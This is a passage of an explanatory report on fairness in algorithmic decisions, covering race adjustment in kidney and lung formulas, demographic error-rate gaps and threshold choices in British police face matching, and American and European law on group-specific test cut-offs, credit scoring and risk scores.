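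*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) reports that Charles Manski and colleagues have questioned several of the usual arguments against using race. A screening rule needs only to predict who is ill, and race can help it do so even if, as critics say, race is a social category rather than a biological one and has not been shown to cause the illness. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries by Adibi's team, 75.3 per cent were comfortable with race as a predictor in medical calculators, but only 47.1 per cent were comfortable with postcode, a common substitute. Between 22.1 and 42.9 per cent, depending on the formula, did not see themselves in the racial categories offered.

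### Kidneys and lungs: when the adjustment did harm

The strongest evidence against race adjustment comes from kidney disease. Doctors use the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) to judge how well the kidneys filter blood. In the United States, patients can start accruing waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. Until 2021, the usual formulas raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16 to 21 per cent (Oza, 2026, *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*). A Black patient's unadjusted eGFR therefore had to fall to about 17 before the official figure reached 20.

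Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that they reached the transplant threshold sooner without the race adjustment. The earlier date alone doesn't prove that the unadjusted estimate is more accurate. The study also found that the common estimates matched direct measurements of kidney function poorly, so there was little reason to trust an adjustment that kept people off the transplant list.

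The kidney rule used race in its score and one threshold for everyone, as does the diabetes rule that helps Asian patients. The race adjustment in the diabetes score corrects an underestimate of need, whereas the one in the kidney score made Black patients look healthier and delayed their access to a scarce treatment.

Including race makes the same diabetes score mean the same risk across groups, but it can do the opposite in lung tests. Doctors compare the air a patient can breathe out with the amount expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Adibi and Sadatsafavi review studies which found that the same volume of air goes with the same risk of death in Black and White people. If doctors use a lower expected amount for Black patients, a Black patient has a higher risk than a White patient with the same adjusted score. But the adjustment can help Black people who need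 to pass a lung test for a job. American safety regulators required it for cotton workers in 1978 to prevent discrimination in hiring. Whether to include race therefore depends on what the score is for, as well as on how well it predicts.

### Removing race, and what has changed

By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from formulas for kidney function, lung function, heart-disease risk and the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies refused to remove it from calculators for chest surgery and bone fractures, because they judged that the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved patients. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that 42 risk calculators and guidance on 15 medications still used race or ethnicity in March 2025.

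KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes the movement as still spreading in late 2026, but hospitals lagged behind the guidelines. McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reports that hospitals had adopted even the race-free kidney formula of 2021 unevenly. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations urged hospitals to use race-free estimates when choosing drugs and doses as well.

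The best evidence on effects comes from a remedy for past harm: from January 2023, American transplant programmes had to backdate the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old kidney formula had held back. This remedy is group-aware, since it uses race to undo an earlier use of race. HealthDay's *wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) reports a study of 181,314 candidates by Khazanchi and colleagues. By June 2025, 21,119 people had been credited with extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates and no significant change for everyone else. Khazanchi cautions that other patients may have avoided a loss only because more kidneys became available in those years.

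The remedy also depended on old medical records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 109 of 274 eligible Black patients at one centre got waiting time back, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory results. People who had seen a doctor regularly before their kidneys failed were more likely to have such records.

There is less evidence that the new formula changes everyday care. According to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*, twelve health systems around Philadelphia stopped using race in four tools, and 721 patients moved onto or up the kidney transplant list after the switch to a race-free formula. But the study in Stanford's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* found no evidence that the new formula had changed the care decisions it examined. The researchers think low income, lack of insurance and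 poor access to doctors probably contribute more to inequalities in kidney disease.

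## Police face matching: one threshold and different false-match rates

Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so errors in face matching come from the photographs and the software. A better system can remove these errors, while changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for another. This differs from predicting diabetes, where a risk of 2 per cent may be the best estimate anyone can make.

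When British police have an image of an unknown person, such as one from a doorbell camera, they can use software to look for similar faces among the about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

### How one threshold gives different error rates

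The software turns each face into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software reports a possible match. The rule is group-blind because it uses the same threshold for everyone and doesn't take race or sex as an input, although a face reveals a good deal about both.

The positive outcome here is that the person in the image is in the database. A false positive occurs when a search returns a candidate for someone who isn't in the database, and a false negative occurs when a search fails to find someone who is.

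False positive rates differ when the software scores unrelated people in one group as more similar than unrelated people in another. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), published by NIST, the American standards institute, reports that one algorithm, at a single threshold, wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

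A search multiplies these rates, because it compares one face with the whole database. NIST imagines a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men and zero between the sexes. A search for a woman who isn't in the database then has about a 20,000/100,000 = 20 per cent chance of a false positive, and a search for a man has a 0.8 per cent chance. (The exact figure for women is 18 per cent, because some searches produce more than one false match.)

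Base rates don't affect this gap, since the false positive rate counts only searches for people who aren't in the database. The usual explanation is the training data. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says that a group's scores can shift if the training images include too few of its members. Developers also rarely train their systems to equalise false positive rates. Poor photographs, such as underexposed pictures of dark skin, mostly cause false negatives, whereas the gaps in false positives appear even with excellent photographs.

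### The British test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that police use, made by the company Cognitec. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mainly actors, extras and police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 images. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who weren't. The database had about 30,000 images for each combination of race and sex, so unequal numbers can't explain the differences in false positive rates:

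| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |

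At a threshold of 0.80, the false-match rate for Black women is nearly 100 times the rate for white women. That ratio is imprecise because the figures for white people at this threshold rest on about one false match, but at 0.75 the rate for Black women is still 12 times as high. Comparing races alone would hide part of the problem, because the 5.5 per cent rate for all Black people at 0.80 is not close to the rate for either Black women or Black men.

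False negative rates at 0.80 were much closer, between 0.4 and 1.4 per cent. The software therefore nearly met equal opportunity at this setting but badly violated predictive equality.

A false positive mostly harms the person in the database whom police may now treat as a suspect, rather than the person in the submitted image. The two are usually of the same race and sex. The laboratory estimated each group's share of false top matches if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests, using a threshold of 0.70 and the same balanced database. Asian men would make up 27 per cent of the false top matches, compared with 7 per cent of arrests, and Black women 9 per cent, compared with 1 per cent of arrests.

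Police can also search without a threshold and look at a fixed number of the most similar faces. The software's false positive rate is then 100 per cent for every group, and in the test it missed almost nobody. Like the lender's rule of approving everyone, this rule is group-blind and has equal error rates, but people must reject all the false matches.

The Home Office relies on a trained operator and then an investigating officer to check each possible match, and police may not act on the software's result alone. The laboratory didn't test whether these checks remove the gap in false-match rates between groups. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) warns that people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially those from a group they rarely see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts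 at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, as of March 2026. British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake.

### Raising the threshold for everyone

Police chiefs learned of the gap in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used internal documents to show that the chiefs reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting too few leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had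 told it about the bias until the week before the results came out.

The Home Office won't disclose the threshold police currently use, but it says that at that setting the software finds more than 99 per cent of people who are in the database. In the laboratory's test, that would mean a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

Many of the leads lost in the fall from 56 to 14 per cent may have been false. Suppose the higher threshold still found 92 per cent of the people who were in the database and produced no false positives, as a threshold of 0.90 did in the test. Then only about 15 per cent of searches were for someone in the database, and nearly three-quarters of the original possible matches were wrong. Real police images are often much worse than the test photographs, so the higher threshold probably missed more than 8 per cent of the people it could have found. We can't work out how many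 good leads the police lost from the two percentages alone.

The test does show how a higher threshold affects false negative rates:

| | 0.80 for all | 0.85 for all | 0.90 for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.8% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 0.6% | 2.0% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 1.1% | 4.7% | 17.0% |
| White women | 1.4% | 3.2% | 7.9% |
| White men | 1.2% | 3.0% | 9.5% |

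At a threshold of 0.90, the false positive rate is zero in every group, but the software misses 17 per cent of Black men and only 1 per cent of Asian men. Raising the threshold this far achieves predictive equality, which requires equal false positive rates, but widens the gap in false negative rates, which equalised odds also requires to be equal. This may be acceptable in police work, because a miss harms the investigation but not the person in the image. A threshold of 0.85 removes most of the false positives and adds far fewer misses than 0.90, raising the overall miss rate from 1.0 to 2.6 per cent.

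NIST advises users to choose a threshold that keeps the false positive rate acceptable for the worst-affected group. This limits the harm to every group but does not equalise it, because the other groups will have lower false positive rates.

### Setting thresholds by group

The laboratory didn't test group-specific thresholds, but we can work out their effect from its figures. With a threshold of 0.85 for Asian people and Black women and 0.80 for everyone else, the groups' false positive rates would range from 0.0 to 1.2 per cent and their false negative rates from 0.4 to 2.0 per cent. If the six groups are equally common, using these thresholds instead of 0.85 for everyone would cut the average false negative rate by about half and raise the average false positive rate from about 0.3 to 0.4 per cent. The groups' error rates would probably be less similar on new images, because we chose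 and judged the thresholds on the same small test.

In Broward, separate cut-offs held Black and white defendants to different standards of risk, but in face matching a single threshold applies different standards to the two groups. The best match scored between 0.80 and 0.85 in about 1.8 per cent of searches for white people who were in the database and 0.04 per cent of searches for white people who weren't. For Black people the figures were 2.4 and 4.9 per cent. If half of all searches are for people in the database, a match in this range is right about 98 per cent of the time for white people but only 33 per cent of the time for Black people. So even someone who cares about calibration but not error rates would have a reason to raise the threshold for Black people.

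Setting a separate threshold for each group is difficult in practice because the police don't know who is in the image. NIST explains that systems use one threshold because they usually can't adjust it to the person in the photograph. An officer or another program would have to guess the person's race and sex, which would cause the same problems as guessing them in hiring. If a program mistook a random tenth of Black women for Black men and applied the lower threshold to them, the false positive rate for Black women would rise from 1.2 to 2.1 per cent.

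A system could avoid guessing by using the race and sex in each custody record and requiring a higher score before it returns someone from an affected group. This would work fairly well because most false matches are between people of the same group. The rule would still be group-aware, and it would depend on the records being accurate.

### Using a better algorithm

The remaining option is to change the score. If matching pairs have the same score distribution in every group, and the same is true of non-matching pairs, any single threshold gives the same error rates in every group. This condition is stronger than identical ROC curves, which may still require a different threshold for each group.

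Equal error rates are also possible without identical distributions, if the scores of matching and non-matching pairs don't overlap. An algorithm that the Home Office has bought from Idemia separated the two completely in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), which used the same volunteers and photographs as before. In searches for people who weren't in the database, the best match never scored above 3,051, while the correct match for people who were in it never scored below 3,981. With any group-blind threshold between these scores, such as 3,500, the false positive and false negative rates were both zero in every group.

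The scores still differ between groups. At a threshold of 2,212, 2 per cent of searches give a false positive overall, but the rate is 3.8 per cent for Black women and 0.8 per cent for Black men. At 7,727, the software finds 98.3 per cent of Asian men but 90.2 per cent of Black women. These gaps are far smaller than the old software's nearly hundredfold gap in false positives, and they have no effect at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 because nobody's scores fall in that range.

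Better measurement can make group-blindness and equal error rates compatible, whereas the old score allowed only one of them. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more varied training data, because Idemia's algorithm is a different product, not a retrained version of the old one. The old algorithm was also outdated, as Cognitec released it in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

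The new software could in principle recognise that a face is a woman's and adjust the score. But facial features, unlike hair length in hiring, are what the system is supposed to compare.

### How near the best systems come

The algorithm's perfect results on 401 people may not hold in use. The test included 60 Black women and produced no false positives among them. That is compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 0.5 per cent if each search is independent, or as much as 5 per cent if searches using the same woman's photographs tend to succeed or fail together. The test photographs were also mostly clear, and the real database is about 100 times as large as the one tested. When software compares faces one by one, a database ten times as large produces roughly ten times as many false positives while the rate is low, though some systems keep the rate nearly constant. The Home Office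 planned to try the new algorithm in operation in early 2026.

NIST's tests are much larger, with 858,098 search images and a database of about 350,000 people from Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2 per cent of searches for East European women give a false positive. At that threshold, one algorithm's rate for East Asian women was roughly 40 per cent, about 200 times as high. East Asian women outnumbered East European women in the database by 3.4 to 1, which accounts for only a small part of the gap. With the best algorithm among NIST's examples, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. Another algorithm, which Grother showed in June 2026, had a rate of 1 in 16 for East Asian women, about 30 times the rate for East European women.

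NIST concludes that leading algorithms are very accurate, but that their error rates generally still differ between demographic groups, much more for false positives than for false negatives. Some developers have reduced these gaps since 2019. Grother advises buyers to avoid algorithms with large gaps and to press developers to fix them.

Even if a developer equalised the false match rates, police searches might still produce more false positives for one group than another. In NIST's hypothetical database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, a false match rate of 1 in a million for both sexes would give false positives in 2 per cent of searches for women and 8 per cent of searches for men. A police force that arrests one group more often puts more people from that group in the database, which exposes the group to more false matches even with the same software and threshold. This difference becomes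 negligible only when the false match rate is close to zero.

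## Employment tests in United States law: a ban on group-specific cut-offs, and how other rules compare

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans American employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on job tests. Its wording also covers the other parts of the standard method for equalising error rates. How much employers can still do with group data is disputed.

### Two kinds of discrimination

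Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main American law against discrimination at work. It prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer cannot justify such treatment with a generalisation about the group, even an accurate one. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer had made women pay more than men into the pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court ruled against the employer because Title VII protects individuals, and many women die earlier than the average man.

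Title VII also covers disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice excludes more of one group without a good enough reason. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required workers to have a high-school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. These requirements excluded black workers at a higher rate, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

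A claim now has three steps. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Neither doctrine requires equal error rates. Disparate impact usually concerns selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines from 1978, a group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

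### Adjusting scores before 1991

In the 1980s, many state employment agencies adjusted scores on a job test, the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), by race. About 30 agencies used the test to assess some 600,000 applicants a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*. The Labor Department encouraged them to rank black and Hispanic applicants only against others of the same group, a practice known as race-norming, and employers saw only the resulting percentile. For one family of jobs, a raw score of 283 put a black applicant at the 70th percentile, while a white applicant needed 327.

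A committee reviewed this system in 1989, in the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*. One of its examples was a study of 136 carpenters who were already in work. They took the test, and their supervisors rated them. Here the positive outcome is good work and the positive decision is a pass:

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate (good workers who failed) | 11 of 71 = 15% | 8 of 16 = 50% |
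| False positive rate (poor workers who passed) | 9 of 20 = 45% | 5 of 29 = 17% |
| Good workers, of all who passed | 60 of 69 = 87% | 8 of 13 = 62% |
| Pass rate | 69 of 91 = 76% | 13 of 45 = 29% |

The committee saw in these numbers the same conflict that later arose over COMPAS. The test favoured black carpenters when judged by how people with the same result performed at work, but it was biased against them when judged by its error rates. The numbers are small, and the supervisors may have been biased.

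The committee called a test "performance fair" if, among people who do the job equally well, each group has the same distribution of scores. This is equalised odds applied to scores, and Hardt and colleagues named equalised odds 27 years later. The committee recognised that a test can rarely meet both standards, as Kleinberg and colleagues later proved for risk scores.

It even worked out the correction. Let m be the gap between the groups' average scores, in standard deviations, and r the correlation between score and performance. If a given score predicts the same performance in both groups, a gap of m in scores goes with a gap of rm in average performance. Among people in the same group, each extra standard deviation of performance goes with r extra standard deviations of score, so the performance gap accounts for only r × rm = r²m of the gap in scores. The remaining

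(1 − r²)m

separates people who work equally well. Adding this amount to every minority score removes the difference. With r = 0.3 and m = 1, the correction is 0.91, almost as large as the full point that race-norming adds. With a perfect test it would be zero.

The correction greatly changed who was referred to employers. With a correlation of 0.2 and a gap of 0.9, a cut-off that referred 20 per cent of majority applicants would refer 4 per cent of minority applicants on raw scores, 19 per cent with the performance-based correction and 20 per cent with race-norming. Either adjustment lowered the correlation between score and performance only from 0.22 to 0.20. A group-blind alternative, choosing at random among everyone above a minimum score, lowered it to 0.13 or less and helped minority applicants much less.

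The committee recommended keeping some form of score adjustment. William Bradford Reynolds, formerly the government's chief civil rights lawyer, considered race-norming intentional discrimination.

### The 1991 ban

Congress sided with Reynolds two years later, with hardly any opposition from either party. Section 106 of the 1991 Act makes it unlawful, when selecting or referring people for jobs or promotions, to "adjust the scores of" employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores" or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

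Adding 0.91 to one group's scores is an adjustment, and group-specific thresholds are different cut-offs. The lottery that Hardt and colleagues use when ROC curves differ would alter the results. So an employer can't lawfully use any part of their method to treat job test results differently by race or sex.

The ban also prevents an employer from using group membership to make a score more accurate. If a test understates how well women will perform, the employer can't add the missing points to women's scores, even if the corrected scores would be calibrated within groups.

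The Act doesn't define an employment-related test, so courts may have to decide whether a program that ranks CVs counts as one. Even if it doesn't, the general rule against disparate treatment prohibits much of the same conduct. Section 106 doesn't limit the ban by the employer's purpose, although Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a course outline, calls the ban open to interpretation and describes it as aimed at adjustments made afterwards solely to remove adverse impact.

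Equal error rates would not necessarily protect an employer from a disparate-impact claim either. Suppose a new test passed 80 per cent of good carpenters and 20 per cent of poor ones in both groups. With the base rates in the study, 67 per cent of white carpenters and 41 per cent of black carpenters would pass. The second rate is 62 per cent of the first, so the test would fail the four-fifths rule even though it satisfies equalised odds.

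### What an employer can still do with group data

An audit measures results without altering them, so the ban on group-specific cut-offs doesn't apply to it. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. These compare selection rates or scores, not error rates, which are harder to audit because an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed. The carpenters' study avoided this problem by testing people who already had the job.

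Using an audit to choose a test is riskier. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did much better than black candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose such a suit. The majority reasoned that if an employer can't rescore a test by race, it can't discard the test to get a better racial distribution.

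However, the majority also accepted that an employer may consider how to design a test so that everyone has a fair opportunity, as long as it does so before giving the test. A developer who compares the error rates of several group-blind models before using any of them is like that employer, while one who replaces a model after seeing whom it selected looks more like New Haven.

An older appeals court ruling, *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), went further. Nassau County had given police candidates a 25-part exam and then counted only nine parts, partly because that combination reduced the racial gap in scores. The court allowed this because the county scored everyone in the same way. But the county chose the nine parts after candidates had taken the exam, so the ruling may not survive *Ricci*.

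Illinois also offers an early precedent for training with group data. From 1985, after a lawsuit by the Golden Rule insurance company, the state assembled its licensing exams for insurance agents using group data on each question. It favoured questions that at least 40 per cent of candidates answered correctly, and on which the shares of black and white candidates answering correctly differed by no more than about 15 percentage points. The finished exam was group-blind. According to the National Academies committee, this method reduced the difference in performance only modestly. Very easy and very hard questions tend to have the smallest racial gaps, and the rule excluded the very hard ones.

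In a 2001 case about Chicago firefighters, a federal appeals court accepted banding (treating all scores within a range as equal) as a normal way to simplify scores. It added that banding would be forbidden race-norming if it were adopted to make black candidates' lower scores look higher. On that reasoning, a rule that ignores race can still be unlawful because of its purpose.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel takes a broad view of this danger in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a formal opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The office argues that even race-neutral steps are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance. A training method that penalises unequal error rates might fit this description, although its designer could reply that it aims for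 equal accuracy for qualified people rather than racial balance.

The Office of Legal Counsel still keeps the third step of a disparate-impact claim. In its view, an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparity can support an inference of discrimination. An employer can't identify such an alternative without comparing results by group. Choosing the less disparate of two equally accurate models, before using either, therefore seems to be one of the safer uses of group data, whereas giving up accuracy to equalise error rates is harder to defend.

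An employer can also move the single cut-off for everybody. In *Lanning*, a case about a fitness test, a federal appeals court held that a cut-off with a disparate impact must measure the minimum qualifications for the job, as the Federalist Society's *The U.S. Department of Education and Two Court Decisions Probe the Limits* explains. Lowering a cut-off that is too high helps good workers in every group who narrowly failed, but it rarely makes both error rates equal across groups.

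### Does using race inside an algorithm always count as disparate treatment?

Hellman argues that it doesn't, and that a mistaken belief to the contrary discourages designers from making algorithms fairer and more accurate. The argument depends on how the algorithm uses race. In the earlier example about unstable housing, an algorithm could use race to decide how much weight to give a defendant's housing, without treating anyone's race as a sign of danger in itself. Hellman also points out that American courts don't treat every official use of race as suspect. For instance, the census collects people's race, and police may use it to describe a suspect.

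The opposing view relies on *Ricci* and on *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina unlawful. The Court objected, among other things, that the programmes used race as a negative for some applicants and had no clear end point. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting-rights case, it wrote that strict scrutiny applies if race "played a role" in a government decision. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that using race is necessary for a compelling purpose, which it rarely manages.

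Hellman wrote before the last two rulings, which make the argument harder to defend. Two defendants with the same housing record but different races would get different scores, so race would have played a role for both. But the admissions case concerned universities, and none of these rulings was about a statistical model that uses race to weigh other evidence.

The argument helps little with job tests, because section 106 applies whether or not the use of race counts as disparate treatment under the general rule. The argument matters more for government risk scores.

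### Sex in a risk score

The best-known ruling on sex in a risk score is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges after a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison after seeing his high-risk COMPAS score. Loomis argued that the score violated due process, the right to a fair procedure, partly because it took sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that if including sex makes the score more accurate, including it serves defendants as well as the courts and isn't discriminatory. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in choosing the sentence. Scores must now carry written warnings about their limits, and a judge may not treat a score as decisive.

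Accuracy therefore justified using sex in *Loomis* but not in *Manhart*, where Title VII applied. Loomis didn't bring a claim under the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment by the state, so the ruling doesn't settle whether that clause allows sex in a risk score. The court also didn't consider a separate threshold for women.

A score that used race would face much stronger objections. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), a psychologist had testified in a Texas death-penalty case that being black made the defendant statistically more likely to be violent. The Supreme Court ruled for the defendant and stressed that American law punishes people for what they do, not who they are.

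### Credit

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, places a similar restriction on lenders. It generally prohibits them from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, so an ordinary lender could not lawfully use the group-specific thresholds in the TransRisk study. Age is a partial exception, since a statistically sound scoring system may use it if it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them.

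Lenders also have less group data than employers. They must collect applicants' race and sex for most mortgages, but for other loans they generally can't ask, except for limited purposes such as testing their own compliance. A credit-card company that wants to compare error rates may have to guess customers' race from names and addresses, and wrong guesses can distort the comparison.

The law is unsettled on whether a lender may use such data to train a group-blind model. Training happens before any particular application, but a court could still regard training on such data as considering race in an aspect of lending. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to focus their compliance programmes on disparate treatment and proxy discrimination, so using a feature chosen because it reveals race would be especially risky.

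### The European Union

European data protection rules generally forbid processing data on ethnicity, religion, health and some other sensitive matters, which makes it hard to check for bias. Article 10(5) of the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit-scoring tools, process such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

To meet the conditions, the provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must protect the sensitive data, limit and record access to them, and not pass them to anyone else. It must also document why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Sex isn't on the list of sensitive data, so providers can process it under the ordinary rules.

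In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use them. It also proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. A developer would need to check which version applies before relying on the permission.

The exception covers only the processing of sensitive data. Training a group-blind model with such data fits it well, but applying separate thresholds would need its own justification because it treats people differently. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the European Court of Justice struck down a provision that had let insurers charge men and women different prices on the basis of accurate statistics. EU law permits some positive action, but in *Kalanke* (1995) the same court rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men.

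### The position at the end of 2026

The American government has withdrawn much of its support for disparate-impact claims. Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 directed agencies to remove the doctrine from their guidance, rules and enforcement (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). In credit, a new version of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026, eliminating the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact, and adding restrictions on special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

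The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on employment on 9 June. The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination. Employers could defend a practice by showing that it is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests would be presumed to be job-related. This would be much easier for employers than the standard in *Lanning*.

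Title VII has not changed. The opinion doesn't have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, and workers can still sue. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former EEOC leaders consider the opinion risky for employers who rely on it. Former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring.

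The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, which include guidance on audits, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Greene's *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (2026) reports that in July the EEOC voted to propose ending the yearly reports in which larger employers count their workers by race, sex and type of job. Those reports can't be used to calculate error rates, because they leave out rejected applicants. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for disparate impact.

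Despite the new credit rule, mortgage lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws still apply, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. Under California's employment regulations, whether an employer tested for bias is relevant evidence in a discrimination case. On 29 October two organisations, including the National Urban League, sued in Massachusetts to challenge the credit rule, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

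A case about school admissions may matter most for group-blind rules. Four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, admit pupils by a lottery, and pupils from richer schools need higher test scores to enter it. The rule doesn't use race, but Asian American pupils are concentrated in the richer schools, and a group of parents argues that the county designed its policy to admit fewer of them. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils were not under-represented among those admitted, compared with their share of applicants. On 19 October the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the parents must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination, as Balingit (2026) reports in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*.

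The county's rule resembles the best blind rules in the hiring examples, which vary the cut-off with features that suggest a person's group. If the parents win, such rules will be easier to challenge. According to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*, the decision could also affect employment law.

### What a developer may do

| Setting | Compare error rates by group | Use group data to train or choose a blind rule | Use the group in the score or threshold |
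|---|---|---|---|
| American job tests | Yes | Unsettled; safest before use and between equally accurate models | No, for race, colour, religion, sex or national origin |
| American credit | Yes, but group data are scarce outside mortgages | Unsettled | No for race or sex; limited use of age |
| American criminal risk scores | Yes | Unsettled, especially for race | Wisconsin allows sex in the score; race is very unlikely to be lawful; thresholds by sex are largely untested |
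| High-risk systems in the EU | Yes, with strict conditions for sensitive data | Yes, to correct bias, under the same conditions | Usually not, apart from narrow exceptions |

In American hiring, a developer has the strongest legal position if they look for a more accurate test that works equally well for every group, keep evidence that each feature is relevant to the job, and choose the test before anybody applies. A developer who instead adds features because they reveal race or sex takes a considerable legal risk, even if the finished rule doesn't use either as an input.
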